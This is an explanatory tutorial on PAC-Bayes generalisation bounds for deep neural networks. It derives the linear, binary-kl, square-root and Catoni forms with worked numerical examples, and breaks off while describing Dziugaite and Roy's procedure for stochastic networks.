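# PAC-Bayes bounds for deep neural networks and for learners that output distributions

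## Background: guarantees about unseen data, and two ways a learner can output a distribution

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a trained model's error on new data. The limit combines the model's error on its training data with a measure of how far training moved away from assumptions fixed beforehand. These bounds belong to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when success on past examples carries over to future ones. The first results date from the late 1990s. Interest grew a good deal after *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used such a bound to get the first meaningful error guarantee for a modern deep network.

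"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". "Bayes" refers to the use of probability distributions over models, as in Bayesian statistics, although PAC-Bayes theory requires much less.

### Risk and empirical risk

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, opens with an example that we will also use here. A teacher wants to use a student's average homework grade, on a 100-point scale, to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. The teacher has last year's records and considers only rules that predict a pass for anyone at or above some threshold.

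The n records make up the *sample*. Each record is a pair (x, y), where x is the input (the average grade) and y is the label (pass or fail). A *model* h is a function from inputs to labels, so each threshold is a model. The *loss* measures how wrong a single prediction is. In classification it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

Suppose there are 200 students in the records and a threshold of 60 gets 18 of them wrong. The *empirical risk* of that threshold, its average loss on the sample, is r(h) = 18/200 = 0.09. Its *risk* R(h) is its average loss on new data from the same source, which here is the probability that it misjudges a new student. The teacher can compute r(h) but not R(h). The difference R(h) − r(h) is the *generalisation gap*.

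There are two reasons to expect a gap. The 200 students may be unrepresentative. Also, if the teacher tried many thresholds and kept the one that did best on these students, 0.09 is optimistic, because the teacher's choice fits chance features of the sample. This selection problem is far more serious for a neural network, which can adjust millions of numbers to fit its data.

In these definitions, "from the same source" usually stands for the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each record is a separate draw from one fixed, unknown distribution, and future students come from that distribution as well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, rightly call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. If the school rewrites the exam, a guarantee computed from last year's records no longer applies.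 Some newer theorems relax the assumption, but most of the bounds that people compute in practice rely on it.

### What a bound guarantees

If the teacher had fixed the threshold of 60 before looking at any records, a classical result would give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.087, so the risk is at most 0.18. If the teacher instead chose among M thresholds after seeing the data, ln(1/δ) would become ln(M/δ). For the 101 whole-number thresholds from 0 to 100, the square root rises to 0.138 and the bound to 0.23. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the added log(M) to having to learn which of M predictors is best. If the teacher allowed every possible assignment of pass or fail to the 101 grades, there would be 2¹⁰¹ rules, and even a rule with no errors on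 the sample would have a bound of 0.43.

The name "probably approximately correct" goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. As Alquier explains, Valiant considered problems in which some available model makes no errors, so the correct value of the risk is zero. With high probability, the learned model's risk is approximately that value.

The word "probably" refers to the random draw of the sample. *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis* (Shawe-Taylor, 2021) describes δ as "the probability of being misled by the training set". If many teachers each collect their own 200 records from the same source and compute the bound with δ = 0.05, on average at most one in twenty of them will get a false bound, and those teachers cannot tell from their data that it is false. Theorists prefer this kind of statement to one about the average over samples because, as Shawe-Taylor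 points out, a learner has only one sample.

The risk is an average over students. Even if it is guaranteed to be below 0.18, the rule could be wrong about every student who transferred mid-year, provided there are few enough of them.

A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit of this sort, computed from the sample and valid with probability at least 1 − δ. A *certificate* is the bound's value for one trained model. A bound is *vacuous* if it is no better than what one knew without data, for instance that the error rate is at most 100%.

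### Why bounds on the whole model class fail for large networks

A neural network has real-valued weights, so there are infinitely many models to choose from and a bound that depends on ln(M) is useless. The classical replacement for ln(M) is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that the models in a class can label in every possible way. The exam thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can fail the better of two students and pass the worse. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) states that for every model in a class of VC dimension d, the gap is at most √( C(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ), where C is a constant. This bound is small only if the sample size n is considerably larger than d.

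For large networks, the VC bound is far too loose to be useful. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that the VC dimension of a network with W weights and L layers of piecewise linear units grows roughly like W × L × log W. Dziugaite and Roy calculated the bound for a small network with 471,000 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell the low digits from the high ones. The best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million. Even with C set to 1, this only guarantees that the gap is below about 22, and error rates can't exceed 1. Replacing the VC dimension with the parameter count still gives about 2.9. The network's measured test error was 1.8%. By their reckoning, even 72 units in the first layer are too many for the bound to be useful on these images.

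A cleverer measure of the model class seems unlikely to do better, given an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, first with the true labels and then with random ones. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 86% with the true labels and 10%, the level of guessing, with the random ones. A bound that depends only on the model class and the sample size, and holds for every data source, must therefore be at least 0.90 to cover the 90-point gap between training and test accuracy on random labels. The bound has the same value for the true labels, where the gap was 14 points.

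Rademacher complexity is computed on the actual inputs, but it has the same problem because it measures how well the model class can fit random labels. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated state-of-the-art bounds of this type on trained networks and found them vacuous too. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues still described the classical bounds as vacuous for the model classes of deep learning. A useful bound has to take account of which models training arrived at, and PAC-Bayes bounds do this through a pair of distributions.

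### Prior, posterior and the random predictor

Before looking at the data, the designer fixes a distribution P over models, the *prior*. After looking, the learner chooses another distribution Q over the same models, the *posterior*. In the exam problem P might spread its weight evenly over the 101 thresholds, and Q might spread its weight evenly over the ten from 55 to 64, if those all did well on the records. (The letters vary in the literature. Hellström and colleagues write P for the posterior and Q for the prior.)

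The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average, over models drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and the prior gives each of them one half. If the posterior gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, then

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

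If the posterior stays at one half each, the divergence is 0. If it puts all its weight on A, the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A prior that gave A a weight of only 0.01 would raise the original figure from 0.368 to 3.82, and a prior that gave A no weight would make it infinite. The KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. With the original numbers, KL(P‖Q) is 0.511.

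For the 101 thresholds, a posterior concentrated on the single value 60 has a divergence of ln 101 ≈ 4.6 from the even prior, which is exactly the ln(M) in the earlier bound. The posterior spread over ten thresholds has a divergence of ln(101/10) ≈ 2.3, half as much. Committing to one model therefore loosens the bound more than spreading the posterior over several that do about equally well. This is much of the method's appeal for neural networks, since many settings of the weights may perform almost identically.

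The *random predictor*, or Gibbs predictor, draws a new model from Q for each prediction. For a student with an average of 60, it draws one of the ten thresholds from 55 to 64. Six of them are at or below 60, so it predicts a pass in 60% of draws. Its risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over models drawn from Q, and its empirical risk r(Q) is the same average of r(h). A PAC-Bayes bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R(Q) exceeds r(Q) by no more than a term that grows with KL(Q‖P) and shrinks with n. The random predictor is used because it makes the mathematics easiest, although random predictions of exam results are undesirable in practice. A bound on R(Q) does not directly cover a single model or a majority vote among the models.

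The bound holds for every Q at once, so the learner can pick Q after seeing the data, and **the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule**. Q can be a bell curve around the weights of a trained network, the result of numerically minimising the bound itself, or a guess. In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, the prior and the statistical model determine the posterior uniquely. For the exam thresholds, Bayes' rule applied literally might not give a posterior at all. A hard threshold gives probability zero to any record it misjudges, so if every threshold misjudges at least one record, no posterior exists until someone adds a model of the noise.

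The prior does not have to be true, either. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) states explicitly that the guarantee does not depend on any relation between the prior and the source of the data. If a teacher puts nearly all the prior weight on thresholds around 20 and the data point to 60, the KL divergence is large and the bound is loose but still valid. McAllester contrasts this with purely Bayesian methods, which tended to overfit in earlier experiments where their assumptions failed. The theorem does, however, require that P be fixed without looking at the data used to compute the bound.

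### Origins

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) gave the first PAC guarantee for a Bayesian-style method in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. They bounded the risk using the volume of a sphere that fits inside the region of parameter space where every model fits the training data. Shawe-Taylor's later *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* describes this as the first formal link between generalisation and the Bayesian "evidence", the probability that a prior gives to the observed data. The bound still depended on the number of dimensions.

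In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998), McAllester proved a bound for countable lists of models that replaces ln(M) with ln(1/P(h)), so a model the designer had thought likely gets a better guarantee. The same paper gives a result for a random predictor, but the learner could only choose a set of models and had to keep the prior's relative weights within it. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) allowed arbitrary posteriors, and the KL divergence took on its present role. The 2003 paper is the journal version, with a shorter proof that McAllester credits to Robert Schapire. McAllester's 1999 journal article describes the aim as letting the designer encode real knowledge in a prior while keeping guarantees that hold for every i.i.d. source.

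### Two senses of "outputs a distribution"

So far, "distribution" has meant a distribution over models. In *Bayesian Voting Schemes as Large Margin Classifiers*, Cristianini and Shawe-Taylor (1998) use this sense when they mention that Bayesian learning for neural networks is commonly described as returning a distribution over hypotheses instead of one hypothesis. The exam learner does this when it returns Q. Each threshold in Q gives a definite answer, pass or fail.

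A model can also return a distribution as its answer. If we replace the threshold with a smooth curve that assigns each average grade a probability of passing, we have one fixed model with nothing random about it, and its answer for a particular student might be 0.6. A language model is a much larger example. Given some text, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program that writes text by sampling from those probabilities draws tokens from one model's *output distribution*, rather than drawing models from Q.

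The two are easy to confuse because their numbers can coincide. For the student with an average of 60, the random predictor predicts a pass 60% of the time, and the curve gives a probability of 0.6. But the random predictor's 60% comes from uncertainty about where the threshold belongs, and with more records Q would normally narrow until the figure went to 0 or 100%. The curve's 0.6 means that about six in ten students with this average pass, so if it is correct, more data will not push it to 0 or 1.

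Both can occur together. McAllester's 2003 paper gives the example of a learner that returns a weighted mixture of many decision trees (models that sort a case by a series of questions) with probabilities at their leaves, instead of the single best tree. Suppose three trees have posterior weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and give a student probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 of passing. The weights are the distribution over models. Each tree's probability defines an output distribution, as does the mixture's probability of 0.71. McAllester's other example comes from the speech recognition of the time, where engineers blended predictions based on the previous two words with cruder ones based on one word or none. One can derive such a blend as a mixture over an exponential number of small language models.

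In a PAC-Bayes bound, KL(Q‖P) depends only on the distributions over models, so a network with fixed weights counts as one model however complex its outputs are. The output distribution affects the bound only through the loss. The usual loss is the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the student passes, the log loss is 0.51 after a forecast of 0.6, 4.6 after a forecast of 0.01, and infinite after a forecast of 0. McAllester's theorem assumes that every loss is between 0 and 1, so it does not apply directly to the log loss.

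## The PAC-Bayes inequality, derived step by step

Most proofs of PAC-Bayes bounds use the same three tools. The change-of-measure inequality replaces an average over the posterior with an average over the prior, adding a term for the KL divergence between the two. A concentration result bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk for a model drawn from the prior. Markov's inequality then converts a bound on the average over samples into one that holds for all but a fraction δ of samples.

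The learner picks Q after seeing the data, so a bound for a threshold fixed in advance does not cover its choice. With δ = 0.05, such a bound fails on at most one sample in twenty, but the bad samples can differ between thresholds. Foong, Burt and Antorán (2021), in *An Introduction to PAC-Bayes*, warn that "for all models, with high probability" is very different from "with high probability, for all models". Only the second statement lets the learner choose after seeing the data. For finitely many models, the union bound proves the second statement by adding up the failure probabilities, which produces the ln(M) in the earlier bound. Alquier describes PAC-Bayes bounds as a generalisation of that argument to sets of any size.

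### From an average over Q to an average over P

Let φ be any bounded function that assigns a number to each model, and write E_Q and E_P for averages over models drawn from Q and from P. The change-of-measure inequality is

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(φ)].

Alquier traces it to Kullback for finite sets of models and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. To prove it, reweight the prior in favour of models with large φ:

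P_φ(h) = P(h) exp(φ(h)) / E_P[exp(φ)].

The denominator makes the weights sum to 1. Putting P_φ into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖P_φ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[φ] + ln E_P[exp(φ)].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 0, which proves the inequality. Equality holds only when Q = P_φ.

In the earlier example, models A and B had prior weights of one half each and posterior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which gave a KL divergence of 0.368. Let φ be 1 for A and 0 for B. The left side of the inequality, the average of φ under Q, is then 0.9. The right side is the KL divergence plus ln E_P[exp(φ)] = ln((e + 1)/2) ≈ 0.620, which comes to 0.988. The two sides are equal when the posterior weight on A is 0.731. In general, a posterior can raise the average of φ above its value under the prior only by shifting weight from the prior towards models where φ is large,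 and this shift increases the KL divergence.

So far there is no data in the argument, and no assumption about P, Q or the loss.

### Limiting the exponential moment

Now choose φ to be the generalisation gap, scaled by a number λ > 0 that the designer fixes in advance: φ(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)). The inequality becomes

λ(R(Q) − r(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(λ(R(h) − r(h)))].

The average inside the last logarithm is the *exponential moment* of the gap under the prior. It can't be computed because it depends on the unknown risks. But it doesn't depend on Q, and its average over all possible samples has a simple upper bound. Deriving that bound requires all three assumptions of the theorem.

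**The prior must not depend on the data.** The quantity of interest is an average over samples of an average over models. We can swap the order of the two averages only when P is the same for every sample. Otherwise, the result can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, there were 2¹⁰¹ ways of assigning pass or fail to the 101 grades, and even a rule with no errors on 200 records had a bound of 0.43. If a teacher finds such a rule, declares it to be the prior, and takes Q = P, the KL divergence is 0 and the formula gives a bound of about 0.09, as though there had been no search.

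**The examples must be independent.** For a fixed model, exp(λ(R(h) − r(h))) is a product of n factors, one per example. Independence makes the average of the product equal to the product of the averages. If a clerk had entered each of the 200 student records twice, the sample would have 400 rows but only 200 independent factors, and a bound computed with n = 400 would be too small.

**The loss must be bounded.** Hoeffding's inequality says that when each loss lies between 0 and 1, each of the n factors has an average of at most exp(λ²/8n²). Multiplying them gives

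E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − r(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²/8n),

where E_S is the average over samples. This holds for every fixed model, so it also holds after averaging over the prior. A loss with no upper limit can make the exponential moment infinite, and the argument then needs some other restriction on how often large losses occur.

### Markov's inequality, and why every posterior is covered

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Applied to the exponential moment, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

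E_P[exp(λ(R(h) − r(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²/8n) / δ.

Taking logarithms, inserting the result into the change-of-measure inequality and dividing by λ gives a first PAC-Bayes bound:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ + λ/8n.

This is the *linear form*, which Alquier credits essentially to Catoni. As a check, suppose there are M models, the prior is uniform, and the posterior puts all its weight on one model, so that KL(Q‖P) = ln M. The best λ is then √(8n ln(M/δ)), which the designer can compute in advance. It makes the last two terms add up to √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), the same penalty as in the earlier bound for M thresholds.

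The bound holds for every posterior Q at once because the proof uses probability only to bound the exponential moment under P, which does not depend on Q. On any sample where that moment stays within its bound, the change-of-measure inequality gives the result for every Q, so any training method may be used to choose Q. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses this freedom to choose training settings on the same data that it uses for the certificate. This is valid as long as the bound includes the complexity penalty for the model finally chosen.

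This freedom does not extend to the sample size: a bound proved for a fixed n does not cover a learner who keeps collecting data until the certificate looks good. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, show that any PAC-Bayes bound can cover all sample sizes at once if δ is split among them. Giving each n a share of δ/(n(n+1)) loosens the bound at n = 60,000 as much as adding 22 to the KL divergence would. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) also gives bounds that hold for all sample sizes at once. Such bounds usually rest on Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to quantities tracked over time.

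### The binary-kl form

The best λ for the linear form is √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), which depends on Q and hence on the data. The proof requires λ to be fixed beforehand, so plugging in the best value afterwards is a mistake. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point to two papers, from 2020 and 2021, that made this mistake when extending the theory to certain unbounded losses. One of the two teams later repaired its proof.

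A different measure of the gap removes λ. The *binary kl* is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with probability q of heads and the other with probability p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Now run the same proof with φ(h) = n kl(r(h)‖R(h)). The new task is to limit the average of exp(n kl(r(h)‖R(h))) over samples, which Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, does as follows. Because the function is convex, replacing losses between 0 and 1 with coin flips of the same mean can only increase the average. It is therefore enough to consider a model that makes k errors on n examples. The probability of exactly k errors is C(n,k) R^k (1 − R)^(n−k), where C(n,k) counts the ways of choosing which k examples go wrong. For such a sample,

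exp(n kl(k/n‖R)) = (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / (R^k (1 − R)^(n−k)).

Multiplying the two expressions cancels the unknown risk R and leaves the sum over k of C(n,k)(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), which depends only on n. For n = 2 the three terms are 1, 0.5 and 1, so the sum is 2.5. Maurer proves that the sum lies between √n and 2√n. His proof of the upper bound requires n ≥ 8, but *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that a computer check confirms it for smaller n.

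One small step is left. The proof limits the average over Q of kl(r(h)‖R(h)), while the bound should involve the averages r(Q) and R(Q) themselves. Convexity helps again: by Jensen's inequality, the binary kl of the averages is at most the average of the binary kl. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

This is the *binary-kl bound* of Langford, Seeger and Maurer. Langford and Seeger had the overall form in 2001. Maurer improved an earlier version by replacing ln(2n) with ln(2√n) and the divisor n − 1 with n. He calls the improvement "not spectacular". For n = 10,000, the new bound gives the same limit on the risk with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 as the older version gave with 1 in 100.

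Bounding the risk itself requires inverting the binary kl. If c is the right-hand side of the bound, the certificate is the largest p for which kl(r(Q)‖p) ≤ c. The binary kl rises steadily from 0 to infinity as p rises from r(Q) towards 1, so a numerical search can find this p. Hadiji (2024), in *Theoretical Principles of Deep Learning*, recommends Newton's method, which needs only a few steps.

### The square-root form

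Many papers state the result in a simpler form that one can read without a computer. Pinsker's inequality says that kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². Applying it to the binary-kl bound and solving for the risk gives

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

This is McAllester's bound with Maurer's smaller logarithm. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) still uses an older version, with ln(2n/δ) in the same place.

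The square-root form follows from the binary-kl form by Pinsker's inequality, so it can never be tighter. Pinsker's inequality is accurate when q and p are near one half but loose when they are near zero, where the losses vary much less and the binary kl accounts for the lower variance. With no training errors, kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), so the binary-kl certificate is 1 − exp(−c), which is roughly c when c is small, while the square-root form gives √(c/2). If c = 0.01, the certificates are 1.0% and 7.1%. As n grows with the KL divergence held fixed, the first shrinks roughly like 1/n and the second only like 1/√n.

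Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive an explicit formula that keeps much of this advantage: R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + c + √(2 r(Q) c). The square root now contains the empirical risk r(Q), so it is zero when there are no training errors.

### A worked example

Suppose a random predictor has an average error of 3% on n = 60,000 training examples, with KL(Q‖P) = 5,000 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) = ln(9,798) ≈ 9.19, and

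c = (5,000 + 9.19) / 60,000 ≈ 0.0835.

The square-root form gives 0.03 + √(0.0835/2) ≈ 0.03 + 0.204, so the risk is at most 23.4%.

The binary-kl form can be solved by trying values of p. The binary kl from 0.03 to p is 0.037 at p = 0.10, which is below c, and 0.130 at p = 0.20, which is above c. It is 0.080 at p = 0.15 and 0.089 at p = 0.16, and it reaches c just under p = 0.154, so the certificate is 15.4%. This is eight percentage points lower than the previous certificate, with the same predictor, prior and data and no new assumption. The explicit formula of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues gives 18.4%, which is between the two.

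In this example, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only 10.8 to a total of about 5,009 and raises the binary-kl certificate by about 0.02 percentage points. Nearly all of the gap between the 3% training error and the 15.4% certificate comes from the KL divergence, as the following values show for fixed n, δ and training error.

| KL(Q‖P) | Square-root form | Binary-kl form |
|---|---|---|
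| 0 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 12.2% | 7.2% |
| 5,000 | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| 10,000 | 31.9% | 23.3% |
| 20,000 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| 50,000 | 67.6% | 62.6% |
| 120,000 | 103.0% | 88.9% |

The square-root form passes 100% at a KL divergence of about 112,900. The binary-kl form always stays below 100%, because kl(0.03‖p) goes to infinity as p approaches 1, but a guarantee of 99.9% is useless. Guessing is a fairer comparison. With two classes, a coin toss has an error rate of 50%, which the square-root form reaches at a KL divergence of about 26,500 and the binary-kl form at about 33,500. With ten equally common classes, guessing has an error rate of 90%, which the two forms reach at about 90,800 and 126,100.

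So the sharper bound extends the useful range by 25% to 40% here, but it is still not useful for a posterior whose KL divergence is several times the number of training examples. For a network with millions of weights, most of the work is finding a prior and a posterior that are close enough together.

### Catoni's bound and the choice of λ

The third common form comes from Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). For any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

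R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−(λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n)] / (1 − exp(−λ/n)).

The same three tools prove it. This time the measure of the gap is

φ(h) = −n ln(1 − R(h)(1 − exp(−λ/n))) − λ r(h).

When each loss is 0 or 1, the average of exp(−λ r(h)) over samples is exactly (1 − R(h)(1 − exp(−λ/n)))^n. This cancels the other factor in exp(φ), so the exponential moment equals 1 and its logarithm is 0. Catoni's bound therefore has ln(1/δ) where the binary-kl bound has ln(2√n/δ), but the designer has to guess a good λ.

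*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) uses a general theorem by Germain and colleagues, in which any convex function of the empirical risk and the risk can measure the gap between them. The binary-kl and Catoni bounds are special cases, and loosening the binary-kl bound gives the square-root form.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ at once, so a learner can pick the best λ after seeing the data. Because their proof starts from the binary-kl bound, this version has ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). With the best λ, its value is exactly the binary-kl certificate.

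To see why, apply the change-of-measure inequality to a pair of coin flips. Let φ be −a for heads and 0 for tails, with a > 0. The inequality says that

−aq − ln(1 − p(1 − exp(−a))) ≤ kl(q‖p),

and for p > q some value of a makes the two sides equal. So the statement kl(q‖p) ≤ c holds exactly when the left-hand side is at most c for every a. Solving for p turns this into

p ≤ (1 − exp(−aq − c)) / (1 − exp(−a)) for every a > 0.

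With q = r(Q) and a = λ/n, the right-hand side is the Catoni-type bound. Its minimum over a is the largest p that satisfies the condition for every a, which is by definition the inverse of the binary kl. Lamb and colleagues give this argument in one sentence and use the minimum over λ for their certificates.

In the worked example, λ = 30,000 gives a bound of 23.8%, λ = 60,000 gives 17.0% and λ = 180,000 gives 16.8%. The minimum is 15.4%, as before, at λ ≈ 106,300. A poor choice of λ can therefore cancel the entire improvement from the sharper form. A lucky guess for λ in the original theorem would avoid the ln(2√n) term, but that term is only 6.2 here, compared with a KL divergence of 5,000.

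With little data, the term matters much more. For 30 examples, an empirical error of 2%, a KL divergence of 1 and δ = 0.1, the binary-kl certificate is 23.2%, and it would be 16.1% without the term. Langford asked in 2002 whether one could remove it, and Foong and colleagues still treated the question as open in 2021. They showed that no choice of convex function in the general theorem can give a bound tighter than the binary-kl bound would be without the term. In some numerical experiments, a function fitted by a small neural network came close to that limit. Maurer's lower limit of √n is evidence that a proof without the term would need a different approach from the usual one. Maurer also identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step in the existing proof.

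### The Gibbs posterior

Since the bounds hold for every posterior, one can ask which posterior makes them smallest. For the linear form with a fixed λ, there is an exact answer. Only two terms depend on Q, so the task is to minimise

r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ.

Multiplying by −λ turns this into maximising E_Q[−λ r(h)] − KL(Q‖P). The change-of-measure inequality with φ(h) = −λ r(h) says that this quantity is at most ln E_P[exp(−λ r(h))], and that only the reweighted prior attains the maximum. The minimiser is therefore

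Q_λ(h) = P(h) exp(−λ r(h)) / E_P[exp(−λ r(h))].

This is the *Gibbs posterior*. It multiplies each model's prior weight by a factor that falls exponentially with the model's training error, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It also minimises Catoni's bound for the same λ, because that bound depends on Q only through λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P).

Suppose the exam teacher is choosing between two thresholds with equal prior weight, one with 18 errors on the 200 records and one with 24, so their empirical risks are 0.09 and 0.12. With λ = 50, the first threshold gets exp(50 × 0.03) ≈ 4.5 times the weight of the second, so the posterior weights are 82% and 18%. With λ = 200, the ratio is about 400. As λ goes to 0, the Gibbs posterior returns to the prior, and as λ grows without limit, it concentrates on the model with the fewest training errors. The name "Gibbs posterior" comes from statistical physics,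 where the same formula gives the probability of each state of a system from its energy, and λ corresponds to inverse temperature. Catoni's monograph has the subtitle *The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning*. If the loss is the log loss and λ = n, the formula is Bayes' rule.

Alquier points out that if a learner picks the model with the lowest training error, λ appears only in the bound, so a poor choice loosens the guarantee without changing the model. In the Gibbs posterior, λ also determines the predictions. When the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it may well give a predictor that performs poorly in practice.

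Choosing Q and λ together is harder. The binary-kl bound is not convex in Q, so a search can get stuck in a local minimum. With the version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ, one can alternate between computing the Gibbs posterior for the current λ and finding the best λ for that posterior. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe this scheme but note that the bound is not convex in λ.

For a neural network, the Gibbs posterior is impractical to compute exactly because its denominator is an average over every possible setting of the weights. The usual solution is to restrict Q to a simple family, such as Gaussian distributions centred on a chosen setting of the weights, and look for the best member of that family. Hadiji's lectures describe a common approach in which training minimises the square-root form, which is easier to optimise, and the final certificate comes from inverting the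 binary kl.

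## Networks with random weights and a prior fixed in advance

A Gaussian posterior turns a trained network into a random predictor, often called a stochastic neural network, by adding noise to its weights. Each weight i is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean wᵢ, usually at or near its trained value, and standard deviation σᵢ. The prior P has the same form, with means w⁰ᵢ and a single standard deviation τ for all weights.

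### What each weight costs

Because the weights are independent under both distributions, the KL divergence is a sum with one contribution per weight:

KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ [ (wᵢ − w⁰ᵢ)² / 2τ² + ½ ( σᵢ²/τ² − 1 − ln(σᵢ²/τ²) ) ].

The first part is the penalty for moving the weight away from the prior's mean. The second part depends only on the noise. It is zero when the weight is as noisy under the posterior as under the prior, and it grows without limit as σᵢ shrinks towards zero.

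Suppose τ = 0.05. A weight that moves by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the divergence, and one that moves by 0.1 adds 2. Reducing a weight's noise to half the prior's level adds 0.32, to a tenth adds 1.8, and to a hundredth adds 4.1. With no noise the divergence is infinite, so a guarantee for one exact setting of the weights needs other techniques, which are described later.

Each weight adds little to the KL divergence, but a network has many weights. If each of 471,000 weights keeps a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, the total is about 850,000, which is far too large for a useful bound with 55,000 training examples. To bring the total down to about 5,000, the average weight can add only 0.011. A weight whose mean doesn't move stays within that limit if it keeps 90% of the prior's standard deviation. If a weight keeps all of it, its mean can move by 15% of a prior standard deviation. So most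 of the weights have to stay nearly as random as they were before training.

That is only possible if the noise raises the training error very little. A setting of the weights is a *flat minimum* if the training error stays low throughout a large region around it, and a *sharp minimum* if small changes to the weights raise the error a lot. At a flat minimum, the learner can leave σᵢ close to τ and r(Q) barely rises. At a sharp one, it has to accept either a large KL divergence or a large empirical risk. Pitas (2020), in *On Vacuous and Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explains the connection using the simple case where prior and posterior have the same noise level. The second part of the formula then disappears and the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2τ², so doubling the noise level reduces the divergence to a quarter for the same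 distance between the means.

The idea predates its use in PAC-Bayes bounds. According to Dziugaite and Roy, Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997 reasoned that weights in a flat region need fewer digits to write down, because rounding them does not harm the network's performance.

### The forerunner

Langford and Caruana applied this approach to small neural networks in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* in 2001. For each weight in a trained network, they searched for the amount of noise that lowered training accuracy by a set target, such as 1%, while the other weights stayed fixed. Adding all this noise at once would lower accuracy too much, so they rescaled it by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy matched the target. The prior was a Gaussian centred at zero.

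Their networks had two hidden units and only 100 or 200 training examples. The bounds were not vacuous, and they were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best earlier ones for neural networks. The noise typically raised the network's true error by only about half a percentage point on ADULT, a standard benchmark. The bound was a weak guide to when to stop training. It reached its minimum after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, while the true error was lowest at about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other.

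The method does not scale to large networks. When a network has far more weights than examples, changing a single weight usually does not visibly change the error, so testing weights one at a time shows very little about how much noise they can tolerate together.

### The procedure of Dziugaite and Roy

Dziugaite and Roy solved this problem by using gradient descent on the bound to adjust all the means and noise levels at once. They used the earlier task of telling low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9) in 55,000 MNIST images. The task has two classes instead of ten because the standard bounds apply to a loss of 0 or 1 on a two-way choice. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 300 to 1,200 units, and between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters.

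They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, which is legitimate because those weights contain no information about the data. They then trained the network in the ordinary way for 20 passes through the images, which brought the training error to nearly zero.

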